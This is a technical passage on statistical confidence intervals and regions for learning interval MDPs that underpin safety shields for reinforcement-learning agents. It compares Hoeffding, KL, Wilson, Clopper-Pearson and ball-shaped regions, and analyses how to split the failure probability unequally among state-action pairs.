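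The effect also holds for slips that are rare but do occur. Suppose the threshold were 0.005 instead of 0.05 and the observed frequency 0.002 instead of 0.02. Hoeffding's inequality would then require about 550,000 attempts, a hundred times as many as before, because the permitted width is ten times smaller and the number of attempts grows with the inverse square of the width. The KL interval would require about 8,500, roughly ten times as many as before. For strict thresholds, the choice of interval can determine whether a shield is feasible.

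### The Wilson interval and a disputed guarantee

Wilson's interval, from 1927, replaces the binomial distribution with a normal distribution. It contains all q for which the frequency lies within z standard deviations of q:

|p̂ − q| ≤ z·√(q(1 − q)/n).

Here z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ_i/2, which is 3.89 for the running share. The standard deviation is computed from the candidate q instead of the estimate p̂. This makes the interval behave much better than the textbook formula p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which gives an interval of zero length if the agent has never slipped.

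Wilson's interval contains the true value with the promised probability only on average over all p, and for some values of p it misses too often. The continuity-corrected version widens the interval by allowing an extra 1/(2n) on the left side of the condition, because slips come in whole numbers and the normal distribution is continuous. Meggendorfer and two colleagues state as a theorem that the corrected interval contains p with probability at least 1 − δ_i for every p, and they recommend it. Budde and colleagues, including the same three people, list it among the unsound methods. They report that its coverage falls below the promised level at confidence levels of about 95% and above, when p is close to 0 or 1. Newcombe had already measured coverage slightly below the promised level in 1998.

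Shields work at these confidence levels, since a share of 0.0001 means 99.99% confidence. For 1,000 attempts and a slip probability of 0.04, the corrected Wilson interval misses the true probability if the agent slips 15 times or fewer, or 65 times or more. This happens with probability 0.00013, not 0.0001. If all thousand pairs in the running case have this slip probability, the chance of at least one miss is 12%, although the designer allowed 10%. This ordinary example shows that the theorem is false.

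The excess is larger when slips are rarer. If p is 0.000015, again with 1,000 attempts, the agent slips at least once with probability 0.015. A single slip already puts the lower end of the interval at 0.0000155, above the true value, so the interval misses 150 times as often as it should. This happens because the binomial distribution of a rare event has a longer tail towards high counts than the normal distribution, and a smaller share requires the interval to be accurate farther out in that tail.

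For a slip into the pit, these misses don't endanger the agent, because they happen when it slips unusually often, which makes the interval too high and the shield too strict. Misses in the dangerous direction are rarer than the share allows, with probability 0.000004 in the example with p = 0.04. But if the rare outcome saves the agent, the same error makes the action look safer than it is. The guarantee for the whole model covers misses in both directions, so it fails.

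Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) use the disputed result in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, which certifies policies for environments that vary, such as a drone flying in changing wind. They learn an interval MDP for each sampled environment, using corrected Wilson intervals with equal shares of a budget of 0.0001, and cite the result for the statement that the true MDP lies in the interval MDP. Their drone model has 86,912 transitions, so if each of them gets an interval, its share is about 10⁻⁹. At that level, an interval for a slip probability of 0.04 after 1,000 attempts misses the true value with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, fifteen times its share. If every transition were like this one, the budget would have to be about 0.0015. That is small next to the overall failure probability of 0.01 they allow, so their numerical results would probably change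 little, but the proof as written does not hold. Replacing the Wilson interval with Clopper-Pearson would repair this step.

Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson for this reason. Their simulation-based checker, MODES, used the corrected Wilson interval by default for probabilities in version 3.1.273 and uses Clopper-Pearson in version 3.1.281.

The following table compares the methods at a share of 0.0001. The last column gives the probability that the interval misses a true slip probability of 0.04 after 1,000 attempts.

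| Method | Upper end after 40 slips in 1,000 attempts | Attempts for an upper end of 0.05, with 2% slips | Attempts for an upper end of 0.05, with no slips | Probability of a miss (0.0001 permitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.110 | 5,500 | 1,981 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.093 | 1,700 | 496 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| KL | 0.074 | 820 | 194 | 0.000008 |
| Wilson, corrected | 0.072 | 830 | 308 | 0.00013 |
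| Clopper-Pearson | 0.070 | 670 | 194 | 0.000067 |

The corrected Wilson interval misses the true failure probability too often, but only by lying entirely above it. Its upper limit takes more attempts than Clopper-Pearson's to fall below the threshold, so a designer of a shield against rare failures gains nothing by choosing it.

### Fixing the number of attempts in advance

The numbers of attempts in the table assume an observed frequency of exactly 0.02, but the designer doesn't know the frequency before collecting data. If the true slip probability is 0.02, then with 670 attempts the observed frequency exceeds 0.02 in roughly half of all datasets, and the upper end of the interval then usually stays above the threshold. With 1,000 attempts, the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval falls below 0.05 if the agent slips at most 24 times, which has a probability of about 85% at that slip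 probability. The upper end of a Hoeffding interval doesn't fall below 0.05 with 1,000 attempts even if the agent never slips.

The designer also can't keep sampling until the upper end drops below the threshold, since every interval in the table assumes a fixed n. Budde and colleagues calculated that if one recomputes a 90% Clopper-Pearson interval after every sample and stops as soon as it is at most 0.1 wide, the final interval contains p less than 90% of the time for some values of p. Stopping early is more likely when the data happen to look conclusive, so the procedure selects misleading samples. The verification tool UPPAAL SMC uses this procedure by default when the user asks for a given precision.

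They suggest a valid two-step procedure. The designer uses part of the share of the failure probability on a small first sample, which gives a rough interval for p. The designer then calculates how many more attempts are needed for the least favourable p in that interval, and uses the rest of the share on the final interval. Splitting the share adds few attempts, because the number needed depends on the share only through a logarithm. When the slip is rare, the first sample lets the designer avoid planning for p = 1/2.

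### Why the published comparison understates the gain

Meggendorfer and colleagues compared the intervals on models from the benchmark collection of the model checker PRISM and on a model of a Mars rover, with 52 to 299,024 transitions. They divided δ = 0.1 equally among the transitions and calculated how many samples each method takes to make every interval at most ε wide from end to end, averaging over a hundred values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.1. Compared with Hoeffding's inequality, the corrected Wilson interval reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.29 on average and Clopper-Pearson by 1.28. For both, the smallest factor was 1.20 and the largest 1.44.

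These factors depend almost entirely on the size of the model. For the corrected Wilson interval, Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that the factor approaches 2·ln(2/δ_i)/z² as ε goes to zero. This limit is 1.44 with 52 transitions, 1.31 in the running case with K = 1,000, and 1.20 with 299,024 transitions. It approaches 1 as the share δ_i shrinks further, so on this measure a better interval helps least in the largest models.

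But the comparison assumes p̂ = 1/2 throughout. The paper proves that all three intervals are longest there, and a designer who has to promise a precision before seeing any data must plan for the longest interval. The assumption is reasonable when the task is to learn every transition of an unknown model to a fixed precision. At p̂ = 1/2, though, the variance is 1/4, the value that Hoeffding's inequality assumes. The comparison therefore excludes the main advantage of the other intervals, which is that they narrow when the variance is smaller, and measures only the difference between an exponential bound and the actual tail.

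A shield mostly deals with rare failures. For narrow intervals around a frequency p̂, the factor is multiplied by 1/(4p̂(1 − p̂)), the ratio of the two variances. With K = 1,000, the factor rises from 1.31 to 3.6 at p̂ = 0.1 and to 8.5 at p̂ = 0.04. In the test case, where the interval is not narrow compared with p̂, the factor is 8.2.

Their experiments contain a hint of this. In a second test, they used simulated runs instead of the worst case and measured how much less data their method needs to match the standard method's precision. On a model of a wireless network it needed 13.6 times less data, compared with 3.9 times less in the worst-case calculation for the same model and question. They attribute part of this 3.5-fold gap to the model's transitions, most of which lead to 16 successors with equal probability. At a probability of 1/16 the variance ratio is 4.3, roughly the size of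 the gap. The experiment combines the better intervals with several structural simplifications, and they caution that other causes may contribute, so the result supports the explanation but does not isolate the effect of the intervals.

Meggendorfer and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they assess Bernstein's inequality. They argue that a designer who uses it, or the closely related inequality of Bennett, has to supply a value for the unknown variance, that the only safe value is 1/4, and that Hoeffding's inequality is always better with that value. Their proof uses 1/4 where it should use n/4, the sum of the n variances, but the conclusion still holds after this correction. In the test case, Bernstein's inequality with a variance of 1/4 takes about 5,700 attempts, compared with 5,500 for Hoeffding's.

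The argument is wrong that 1/4 is the only variance that can be used. Testing each candidate q with its own variance q(1 − q) is just as safe and reduces the number to about 1,260. The paper concedes in one sentence that Maurer and Pontil's inequality improves on Hoeffding's when p is away from 1/2, but "empirically only for large n". How large n must be depends on p. With the running example's share of the failure probability, empirical Bernstein gives a narrower interval than Hoeffding from about 250 attempts if the frequency is 0.02 and from about 350 if it is 0.04. At a frequency of 0.3 it takes about 46,000 attempts, and at 0.5 it is never narrower. For a shield against rare failures, a few hundred attempts is not a large number, since both intervals are still too wide to be useful at that point.

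Their practical advice for coins still holds, but for a different reason. Fixing p determines the entire distribution of the number of slips, so there is no need to summarize it by a variance. The KL and Clopper-Pearson intervals use the whole distribution and are narrower in the test case than those from either form of Bernstein's inequality. Bernstein's inequality is useful when each attempt instead yields a number between 0 and 1, such as the risk of the state in which the agent lands. The binomial tails then no longer apply, but the empirical variance is just as easy to compute.

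## Regions for all successors of a pair at once

When a pair has two successors, one interval covers both probabilities. Many pairs have more, as when a gust can push a drone into any of several neighbouring cells. For these pairs, the designer can put an interval around each successor's probability, which makes the region a box, or choose one region for the whole distribution, such as all distributions within some distance of the observed frequencies.

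This section's test case is a pair with five successors, one of them a pit. In 1,000 attempts, the agent fell into the pit 20 times and reached each of the four safe cells 245 times. The pair's share δ_i is 0.0001, as in the running case, and the action's risk is the probability of falling into the pit. A box gives each successor a fifth of the share, 0.00002. The upper bound on the pit's probability is 0.096 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.046 with Clopper-Pearson.

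### The L1 ball

The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is also twice the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any group of successors, because whatever some successors gain, the others lose. Each group behaves like a coin, since an attempt either ends in it or doesn't. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency of a given group is too high by ε/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nε²/2). Leaving out the empty group and the group of all successors, k successors form 2^k − 2 groups, so the union bound gives the radius

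ε = √( 2 ln((2^k − 2)/δ_i) / n ).

Weissman and four colleagues published this bound in 2003. The learning algorithms MBIE and UCRL2 explore by acting as if the most favourable distribution in an L1 ball were true, whereas a shield uses the least favourable one. Moving probability x into the pit takes x away from other successors, which gives an L1 distance of 2x, so a ball of radius ε lets the pit's probability rise by at most ε/2.

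With two successors there are two groups, the slip and the intended move, and ε/2 is √(ln(2/δ_i)/(2n)). This is exactly Hoeffding's width, as Meggendorfer and colleagues also show. The ball therefore has all the slack of Hoeffding's inequality, and with more successors the number of groups adds to it:

| Successors k | Largest rise in one probability, L1 ball | Width per successor, Hoeffding box |
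|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| 16 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| 250 | 0.302 | 0.088 |

The last row is for the running environment with an unknown graph, where any of the 250 states could be a successor. Each additional successor adds about 0.69 to the logarithm in the ball's radius, so for large k the number of samples the ball needs grows in proportion to k. For the box, k stays inside the logarithm, so the number of samples grows only logarithmically with k.

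The L1 ball has an advantage when several successors are unsafe. It limits the total probability that can move, whereas in a box the probability of each unsafe successor can rise by its full width. Suppose the successors are two pits, each reached 10 times, and three safe cells. The Hoeffding box then allows a total risk of 0.172, but the L1 ball still allows only 0.099.

### The KL ball

A KL ball contains every distribution q with n · KL(p̂, q) ≤ R, where KL(p̂, q) = Σ p̂_j ln(p̂_j/q_j) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the observed distribution p̂. In 2010 Filippi, Cappé and Garivier replaced the L1 ball in UCRL2 with a KL ball. Among all distributions that give the pit probability u, the one closest to p̂ keeps the other successors in their observed proportions. Its divergence reduces to the two-outcome value kl(0.02, u), so the pit's upper limit solves n · kl(0.02, u) = R. This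 is the upper limit of the KL interval from the single-probability case, with R in place of L.

The ball's usefulness depends on R. The value R = k · ln(2k/δ_i) is always large enough, because the divergence never exceeds the sum of the k two-outcome divergences, one for each successor against the rest. For the test case this gives R = 57.6 and an upper limit of 0.107, which is worse than the L1 ball's. The radius of Filippi, Cappé and Garivier, which also has to hold at many sample sizes at once, likewise multiplies a logarithm by the number of states.

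Agrawal proved a much better inequality for a fixed sample size in 2020. For R above k − 1, the ball misses the true distribution with probability at most

e^(−R) · (eR/(k − 1))^(k−1).

Setting this equal to 0.0001 gives R = 19.6 and an upper limit of 0.061. The number of successors now matters far less, because only ln R is multiplied by k − 1.

| Region, n = 1,000, pair share 0.0001 | Upper limit on the risk, one pit | Upper limit on the risk, two pits |
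|---|---|---|
| Box, Hoeffding | 0.096 | 0.172 |
| L1 ball, Weissman | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| KL ball, simple radius | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| KL ball, Agrawal's radius | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| Box, Clopper-Pearson | 0.046 | 0.062 |

With one rare pit, the Clopper-Pearson box is clearly the best region and the only one that allows the action at θ = 0.05. With two pits it does as well as the better KL ball, and with more it would do worse. Galesloot and colleagues chose the box for a different reason. It turns the model into an interval MDP, for which there are efficient methods of computing worst-case probabilities.

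### Rewriting a pair as a chain of two-way choices

The 2^k in the L1 radius disappears if no pair has more than two successors, and any environment can be rewritten that way. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, do this for safe policy improvement, where an agent has to improve on an existing policy using a fixed dataset. They replace one draw among k successors by a series of yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the agent lands in successor 1. If not, it moves to an auxiliary state, where the next question is whether it lands in successor 2, and so on. This takes k − 2 auxiliary states, and the answer at step j is yes with probability

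p_j / (1 − p_1 − … − p_(j−1)).

Multiplying the probabilities along the chain gives the original p_j. The data change in the same way, so an attempt that ended in successor 3 counts as "not 1", "not 2" and "3". The rewriting appears only in the proofs, so the learning algorithm stays the same while its sample requirement falls.

In the earlier bound, the number of samples per pair is proportional to ln(2|S||A|·2^|S|/δ), where the number of states |S| in the exponent is used in place of the unknown number of successors. After the rewriting, it is proportional to ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ). With 250 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, the logarithm drops from 183 to 18, a tenfold reduction. Wienhöft and colleagues report a factor of ten at around a hundred states, but their formulas give 4.8. At that size, guaranteeing that the new policy loses at most 0.1 of value still takes more than 10 million samples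 per pair with a discount factor of 0.95. Three-way choices would do as well as two-way ones under Weissman's bound, because 2^k/(k − 1) equals 4 for both k = 2 and k = 3.

The sample formula does not apply to a shield, because it is for discounted reward and grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. A shield cannot discount, since falling into a pit is just as bad late in a run as early. It can still use the rewriting, which preserves the probability of every path, and compute an ordinary confidence interval for each question. The number of attempts that reach a later question is random, but given that number, the answers are again independent coin tosses.

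Switching from a box to the chain saves one interval per pair, leaving four instead of five in the test case. That saving alone has almost no benefit, but the order of the chain's questions matters. Wienhöft and colleagues leave the order open because it doesn't affect the number of states. With KL intervals, the upper limit on the pit's probability is 0.049 if "pit or not?" comes first. If it comes last, the upper limit is the product of four upper limits, some based on only a few hundred attempts, and it rises to 0.067.

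The questions also don't have to form a chain. Wienhöft and colleagues mention a balanced tree. With two pits, the designer can first ask whether the agent fell into either one, which gives a Clopper-Pearson limit of 0.046 on the total risk, compared with 0.062 for the box. The designer must choose the arrangement before seeing the data, which is easy when the pits are known.

Wienhöft and colleagues also give a version with narrower intervals, taken from the beta distribution that results from a uniform prior. A shield needs a guarantee that holds for every value of p, but this one holds only on average over the prior. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid such intervals for that reason. Using Clopper-Pearson intervals instead makes them only slightly wider, because the beta interval's upper end after n attempts is the Clopper-Pearson upper end for the same number of slips in n + 1 attempts.

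### Bounding the risk without covering the distribution

An L1 ball bounds the error in the probability of every group of successors, but the risk of a pair is a single number, the average of the successors' risks weighted by their probabilities. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) argues that a region only has to bound this kind of average on the safe side. The paper deals with reward, where the worst case is a low value, but the same argument works for risk. If the successors' risks are known, the region only needs to contain one distribution whose average risk is at least the true average, and this need not be the true distribution.

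In the test case, the designer could use the pair's whole share of the failure probability on one upper limit for the pit, which is 0.042 by the Clopper-Pearson method. The region could then be a single distribution that assigns 0.042 to the pit and divides the rest among the safe cells. If the true probability of the pit is 0.02, this region does not contain the true distribution, but the bound it gives is still valid. The limit of 0.042 is only a modest improvement over 0.046.

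The successors' risks are usually estimates too, and because they come from the same dataset, their errors may be related to the errors in this pair's frequencies. A bound that holds for any risks fixed in advance may then fail for the ones the shield uses. Petrik and Russell avoid this problem with Bayesian statistics. They start from a prior over transition probabilities and treat the data as given, so the estimated values are fixed numbers and only the true probabilities are uncertain. Their algorithm, RSVF, builds regions that are sufficient for a first guess at the values, then solves the model. If the regions don't cover the resulting values, RSVF adds those values to the list that the regions must cover and repeats the process until every state-action pair's region is sufficient. The process may never end, in which case the remaining pairs use ordinary Bayesian regions.

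This guarantee is only partly suited to a shield. Because the test covers all state-action pairs, the guarantee would bound the risk of every allowed action, provided the agent then follows the policy that RSVF computed. It doesn't cover other policies, whereas a model that contains the true MDP bounds the risk of all of them. The guarantee also depends on the prior, so it doesn't ensure a probability of 1 − δ in one fixed, unknown environment.

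A single upper limit is valid without a prior if the environment has no loops and the number of samples per pair is fixed in advance, because the estimated risks of a pair's successors then depend only on other pairs' samples. The slippery grid doesn't qualify because the agent can move up from B1 to A1 and then slip back down to B1.

In the other case, the ranking of the successors by risk is known. Only the groups "the riskiest", "the two riskiest" and so on then matter, leaving k − 1 groups instead of 2^k − 2. Petrik and Russell use this to replace 2^|S| with |S| in the L1 radius. In the test case it lowers the limit from 0.099 to 0.093, and with 250 possible successors the reduction would be large. The bound holds for all risks that are consistent with the ranking, including estimated ones, so this version suits a shield whose designer can rank the successors beforehand.

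Petrik and Russell tested their method on a single pair with five successors worth 1 to 5, at 95% confidence. Over 200 simulated datasets, regions required to contain the true distribution never gave an invalid bound, while RSVF's bound failed about 5% of the time, as intended. The test favours the Bayesian methods, since the true probabilities came from the prior they assumed. On RiverSwim, a standard small test environment, none of the robust methods failed, so even RSVF was more cautious there than necessary.

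### Weighting successors by how much they matter

A region can also change shape and still cover the true distribution. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, show that the loss from caution depends much less on the region's volume than on how far it extends in the direction that changes the value. They therefore weight each successor so that the region is narrow for successors with a large effect on the value and wide for the rest.

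Their example has three successors with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1, the last of them rare. The return guaranteed at 80% confidence is −0.06 with equal weights and 0.16 with four times the weight on the bad successor. The second figure is slightly too high, since no valid region can guarantee more than 0.153 here, but the extra weight does improve the guarantee. This guarantee is also Bayesian, and it requires the region to contain the true probabilities with probability 1 − δ given the data.

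Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, prove versions that need no prior. Weighting a box means dividing the pair's share of the failure probability unequally among its successors. In the test case, giving the pit 90% of the share lowers its Clopper-Pearson limit from 0.046 to 0.043. For the L1 ball, their formula weights each successor in proportion to how far its value is from the midpoint between the best and worst values. With one pit and four equally safe cells, all five distances are the same, so weighting changes nothing. They expect a box to do better than an L1 ball when only a few successors differ in value from the rest, which is usually the case for a shield.

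Their RiverSwim experiment suggests much larger gains. At 95% confidence, weighting raises the return guaranteed by a Hoeffding box from 490 to 7,156, compared with 655 for the L1 ball. These numbers are hard to reconcile with their theorem. In the same table, an unweighted box at 50% confidence guarantees 805. If the environment has fewer than ten states (the usual version has six), every side of the weighted 95% box must be longer than the corresponding side of the unweighted 50% box. The weighted box then contains the unweighted one and cannot guarantee a higher return.

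The inequalities also assume that the weights don't depend on the data. If the designer derives them from values estimated on the same samples, the stated probability no longer applies. But a shield's designer often knows where the unsafe states are and can set the weights from that knowledge alone.

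## Giving some pairs a larger share

Equal shares are only a convention, since the union bound holds for any shares that add up to δ. A designer can give a pair next to the pit a hundred times the share of a pair in a harmless corner. The weighted boxes above divide one pair's share unequally among its successors in the same way. The differences in importance can be much larger among a thousand pairs.

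Statisticians who test many hypotheses at once have long divided their error probability unequally. In the weighted Bonferroni method, each hypothesis gets the equal share multiplied by a weight, and the weights average 1, as in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (2010). *Frasian Inference* (2012) points out that the weights can express prior beliefs, and that the guaranteed limit on false claims holds even if those beliefs are wrong, though the tests then find less.

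Control engineers call the same idea risk allocation. They divide the probability that a vehicle violates any of its constraints along a planned route, for example by hitting an obstacle. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits the concept to Ono and Williams (2008) and treats the permitted risk as a limited resource. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes equal allocation as simple but generally conservative, and gives no risk to constraints that cannot affect the plan. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) lets the controller set the allocation while it runs.

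Methods that learn interval MDPs have not adopted unequal shares. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) still gives every combination of state, action and successor the same share of the failure probability.

### Deriving the best split

Let w_i be the width of pair i's interval, and let c_i be how much the worst-case risk that matters to the designer increases per unit of w_i. For small widths, uncertainty adds about Σ c_i·w_i to that risk. The best split of δ into shares δ_i minimizes this sum.

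At the minimum, moving a little failure probability from one pair to another must change nothing, so every pair must benefit equally from a slightly larger share. Hoeffding's width is w_i = √(L_i/(2n_i)) with L_i = ln(2/δ_i). A small increase in δ_i reduces c_i·w_i at the rate

c_i / (2δ_i·√(2n_i·L_i)).

Setting this rate equal for all pairs gives

δ_i proportional to c_i / √(n_i·L_i).

L_i varies much less than the other quantities, so the shares are roughly proportional to c_i/√n_i. The width is a convex function of the share, so the shares that equalize the rates give the minimum. A program can find the exact shares in a few rounds by starting with equal L_i, computing the shares, updating L_i and repeating.

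When failures are so rare that the agent has seen none, the exact interval is about L_i/n_i wide. The benefit of a larger share is then c_i/(n_i·δ_i), and the best shares are exactly proportional to c_i/n_i. A pair with few samples gets a larger share in both cases because the same change in L_i narrows its interval by a larger absolute amount.

### What the running case gains

Suppose ten of the thousand pairs lie where the agent has to pass close to the pit. The designer splits the total failure probability of 0.1 into 0.09 for these ten pairs and 0.01 for the other 990. The table compares this split with others. Its sample columns give the number of samples needed for a fixed Hoeffding width, relative to equal shares.

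| Split of δ = 0.1 | Share of each of the ten | Samples, the ten | Share of each of the 990 | Samples, the 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Half spread over all pairs, half over the ten | 0.00505 | 0.60 | 0.00005 | 1.07 |
| 0.09 for the ten | 0.009 | 0.55 | 0.00001 | 1.23 |
| Everything for the ten | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0 | impossible |

If the ten pairs share a failure probability of 0.09, they need 1.8 times fewer samples, or have intervals 1.35 times narrower with the same data. The other pairs need 1.2 times as many samples. Giving the ten pairs the remaining 0.01 as well would reduce the samples they need by only another 2%, and would leave every other pair with the useless interval from 0 to 1.

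The logarithm limits the gain. Even a pair that received the entire failure probability would need only 3.3 times fewer samples than it would with an equal share.

For rare failures, the value of the best split has a simple formula. Let q_i be pair i's fraction of the total Σ c_j/n_j, so that the best share is δ·q_i. The uncertainty added to the risk is then proportional to

ln(2/δ) + H, where H = −Σ q_i ln q_i.

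H is the entropy of the fractions and measures how evenly the importance is spread. It equals ln K if all pairs matter equally and approaches 0 as the importance concentrates on a single pair. Unequal shares therefore replace ln K with H, as though the designer had to cover only e^H pairs. If the ten pairs account for 90% of the importance, e^H is about 22. The sum falls from 9.9 to 6.1, so the added uncertainty is 39% smaller.

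With Hoeffding's inequality and equal sample sizes, the split of 0.09 and 0.01 is optimal only if each of the ten pairs matters about 600 times as much as each of the others. In that case, it reduces Σ c_i·w_i by about a fifth. If each of the ten matters only ten times as much, even the best split reduces the sum by less than 1%.

The logarithm also limits the harm from misjudging importance. In the second row of the table, every pair keeps at least half of its equal share, so each needs at most 7% more samples than with an equal split, however the other half is divided. The ten pairs still get most of the benefit. This kind of split suits a designer who is unsure about the c_i.

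### Actions near the threshold

The sum Σ c_i·w_i treats every reduction in width as useful, but a shield only compares the worst-case risk with θ. Narrowing an interval does nothing for the agent if the shield would allow the action anyway, or would block it either way. Consider actions that lead straight into the pit if the agent slips, each with 1,000 attempts and a Clopper-Pearson interval. At a share of 0.0001, the shield allows an action after at most 24 slips. At 0.009 it allows up to 32 slips, and at 0.00001 only 22. The chance that it allows the action depends on the true slip probability:

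| True slip probability | Allowed, equal share | Allowed, share of 0.009 | Allowed, share of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.02 | 85% | over 99% | 72% |
| 0.03 | 15% | 69% | 8% |
| 0.04 | 0.4% | 11% | 0.1% |

All four actions are safe at θ = 0.05. The larger share helps most at 0.03, where the shield would usually block the action under equal shares, but only by a small margin.

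The theory of weighted testing has the same pattern. Roeder and Wasserman, and independently Rubin and others, derived the weights that detect as many effects as possible on average when the errors are normal. As *Optimal Multiple Testing Under a Gaussian Prior on the Effect Sizes* (2015) notes, these weights are largest for effects of intermediate size. For a shield, the effect is the distance d_i between an action's true risk and the threshold, measured in standard errors. The best share is

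δ_i = the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds d_i/2 + b/d_i,

where the constant b makes the shares add up to δ. The share is largest at d_i = √(2b) and shrinks on both sides.

Suppose the running case has 250 actions at each of the four slip probabilities in the table. The formula gives each action a share of about 0.00004 at a slip probability of 0.01, 0.00017 at 0.02, 0.00019 at 0.03, and less than 0.000001 at 0.04. The best split gives almost nothing to the actions closest to the threshold because 1,000 samples are very unlikely to show that they are safe.

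The formula depends on the true risks, which the designer is trying to estimate. *Frasian Inference* suggests choosing the weights with a prior over the unknown effects. The prior then affects only how many actions the shield clears.

### Moving samples instead of failure probability

A designer who controls the sampling can do better by giving the important pairs more samples instead of a larger share of δ. In the running case with 1,000 samples per pair, raising the ten important pairs to 1,833 samples each narrows their intervals as much as giving each of them 0.09 of δ. If the extra 8,330 samples come from the other 990 pairs, each of those loses about eight samples and its interval widens by 0.4%. Giving the important pairs the larger shares of δ would widen those intervals by 11%.

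More samples can also make an interval as narrow as the designer likes, but a larger share can narrow a Hoeffding interval in the running case by at most a factor of 1.8.

For a fixed total number of samples, the same kind of calculation as above gives sample sizes roughly proportional to c_i^(2/3) under Hoeffding's inequality. The best shares are then also roughly proportional to c_i^(2/3), so a pair with twice as many samples should get about twice the share. In a dataset collected without regard to the c_i, this relation can reverse, because an important pair may have few samples. Unequal shares are most useful for such datasets, like those of Galesloot and colleagues, where the designer cannot collect more samples.

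### Finding out which pairs matter

For a pair i with two successors, the sensitivity c_i of a given action's risk is the expected number of times the agent uses the pair after taking that action and then acting as safely as it can, multiplied by the difference between the two successors' risks. If slipping and moving as intended are equally dangerous, the pair's slip probability does not affect the risk.

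On the slippery grid, the risk of moving right from B2 has a sensitivity of 1 to that move's slip probability, because a slip ends in the pit and the intended move ends in safety. For moving right from A2, the sensitivity is 0.04, because a slip ends in B2, where the risk is 0.04. A shield tests every action, so the designer has to add up a pair's effects over all the tests. Over the six actions on the grid, these effects total about 2.1 for the slip probability at B2 and about 0.16 for the one at A2, a ratio of 13 to 1.

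The exact figures require the transition probabilities, but the graph alone often gives a usable ranking. A pair's c_i is likely to be large if the pair can lead directly into an unsafe state, and small if every path from it to an unsafe state requires several slips. Some pairs cannot affect the risk and need no share.

A simulator gives better estimates of the c_i. The designer computes them from the simulator's probabilities, fixes the shares and then collects data in the real environment. The intervals are valid even if the simulator is inaccurate, because only the shares depend on it. A wrong slip probability would waste some of δ on unimportant pairs. An estimate of c_i that is wrong by a factor of two changes L_i by only about 0.7.

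The third source is the interval model itself. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, calculate how the worst-case value changes when a model parameter changes. A Markov chain is an MDP with a fixed policy. The method first solves the chain for its worst case to find which interval endpoints determine the result. Near that solution, the problem reduces to a system of linear equations. Differentiating this system gives the effect of each parameter. The derivative does not always exist, for example when several choices of probabilities are equally bad, and the method detects such cases.

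These derivatives are quick to compute once the model has been solved. For a chain with 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, computing the worst case took 340 seconds. Computing all the derivatives would take about 160 seconds, by extrapolation, and finding the largest one took 3.5 seconds.

Their example is a vehicle that delivers a package across five types of terrain, each with its own unknown slip probability. The fourth type has the largest effect on the estimated travel time, but it already has 60 samples. One more sample there would lower the upper bound on the travel time by only 0.07 steps, compared with 2.74 for the first type, which has 12 samples. The third type has no effect because the vehicle never crosses it.

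Badings and colleagues use these derivatives to decide where to sample, but one can also convert them into shares of δ. If the interval widths shrink like 1/√n, then c_i/√n_i is proportional to n_i times the size of the derivative with respect to n_i. The first terrain type should then get about 80% of δ, the fourth 10%, the fifth 9% and the second 2%. With δ = 0.1, this division makes the first type's interval 1.2 times narrower than an equal split does. Redistributing the 160 samples by the rule above would give the first type 88 samples instead of 12 and make its interval 2.7 times narrower. Both figures are rough because the derivatives describe small changes and these changes are large.

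The experiments started with 100 samples per parameter and repeatedly added samples for one parameter, on a slippery grid with 100 terrain types and on a drone model with 1,053 parameters. Choosing the parameter with the largest derivative tightened the upper bound faster than sampling uniformly, choosing the widest interval, or weighting each interval's width by how often the vehicle uses that parameter. Each interval had its own 90% confidence level, so the experiments provide no joint guarantee for the whole model. The method also covers only fixed policies, whereas a shield has to evaluate many actions.

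Meggendorfer and two colleagues proposed in their conclusion to use stochastic gradient descent to find the states where a larger share improves the overall result most. Nobody seems to have built this yet. All three also worked on the 2026 paper by Kueffner and colleagues, which still divides δ equally among the pairs in its experiments and mentions as future work that a preliminary sample could determine the distribution of δ. Wienhöft's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Model Checking with Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), lists sampling heuristics inspired by human learning and smaller confidence regions among its contributions, but not unequal shares. Based on the calculations above, one possible reason for the lack of interest is that anyone who can choose where to sample gains more by moving samples than by dividing δ unequally.

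### When the data choose the shares

The union bound applies when the shares do not depend on the sampled outcomes. A designer breaks this condition by computing the c_i from the observed slips and then using the same slips to compute the intervals.

Suppose each of a thousand actions leads into the pit with probability 0.051, so a shield with θ = 0.05 should block them all. The designer tries each action 1,000 times and gives the ten with the fewest slips a share of 0.009 each, because a slightly narrower interval might be enough to clear them. With that share, the upper end of an action's interval is at or below 0.05 if the action slipped 32 times or fewer, which has probability 0.0024. At least one of the thousand actions has a count that low with probability 91%, and the designer's rule always gives it a larger share. The shield therefore allows an action that it should block in 91% of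 datasets, although the designer promised at most 10%.

Each interval on its own is a correct Clopper-Pearson interval for its share, and the shares add up to 0.1. The error comes from picking the ten pairs after seeing the data. If the designer had picked them beforehand, the shield would wrongly allow an action in fewer than 3% of datasets, compared with about 1.4% under equal shares.

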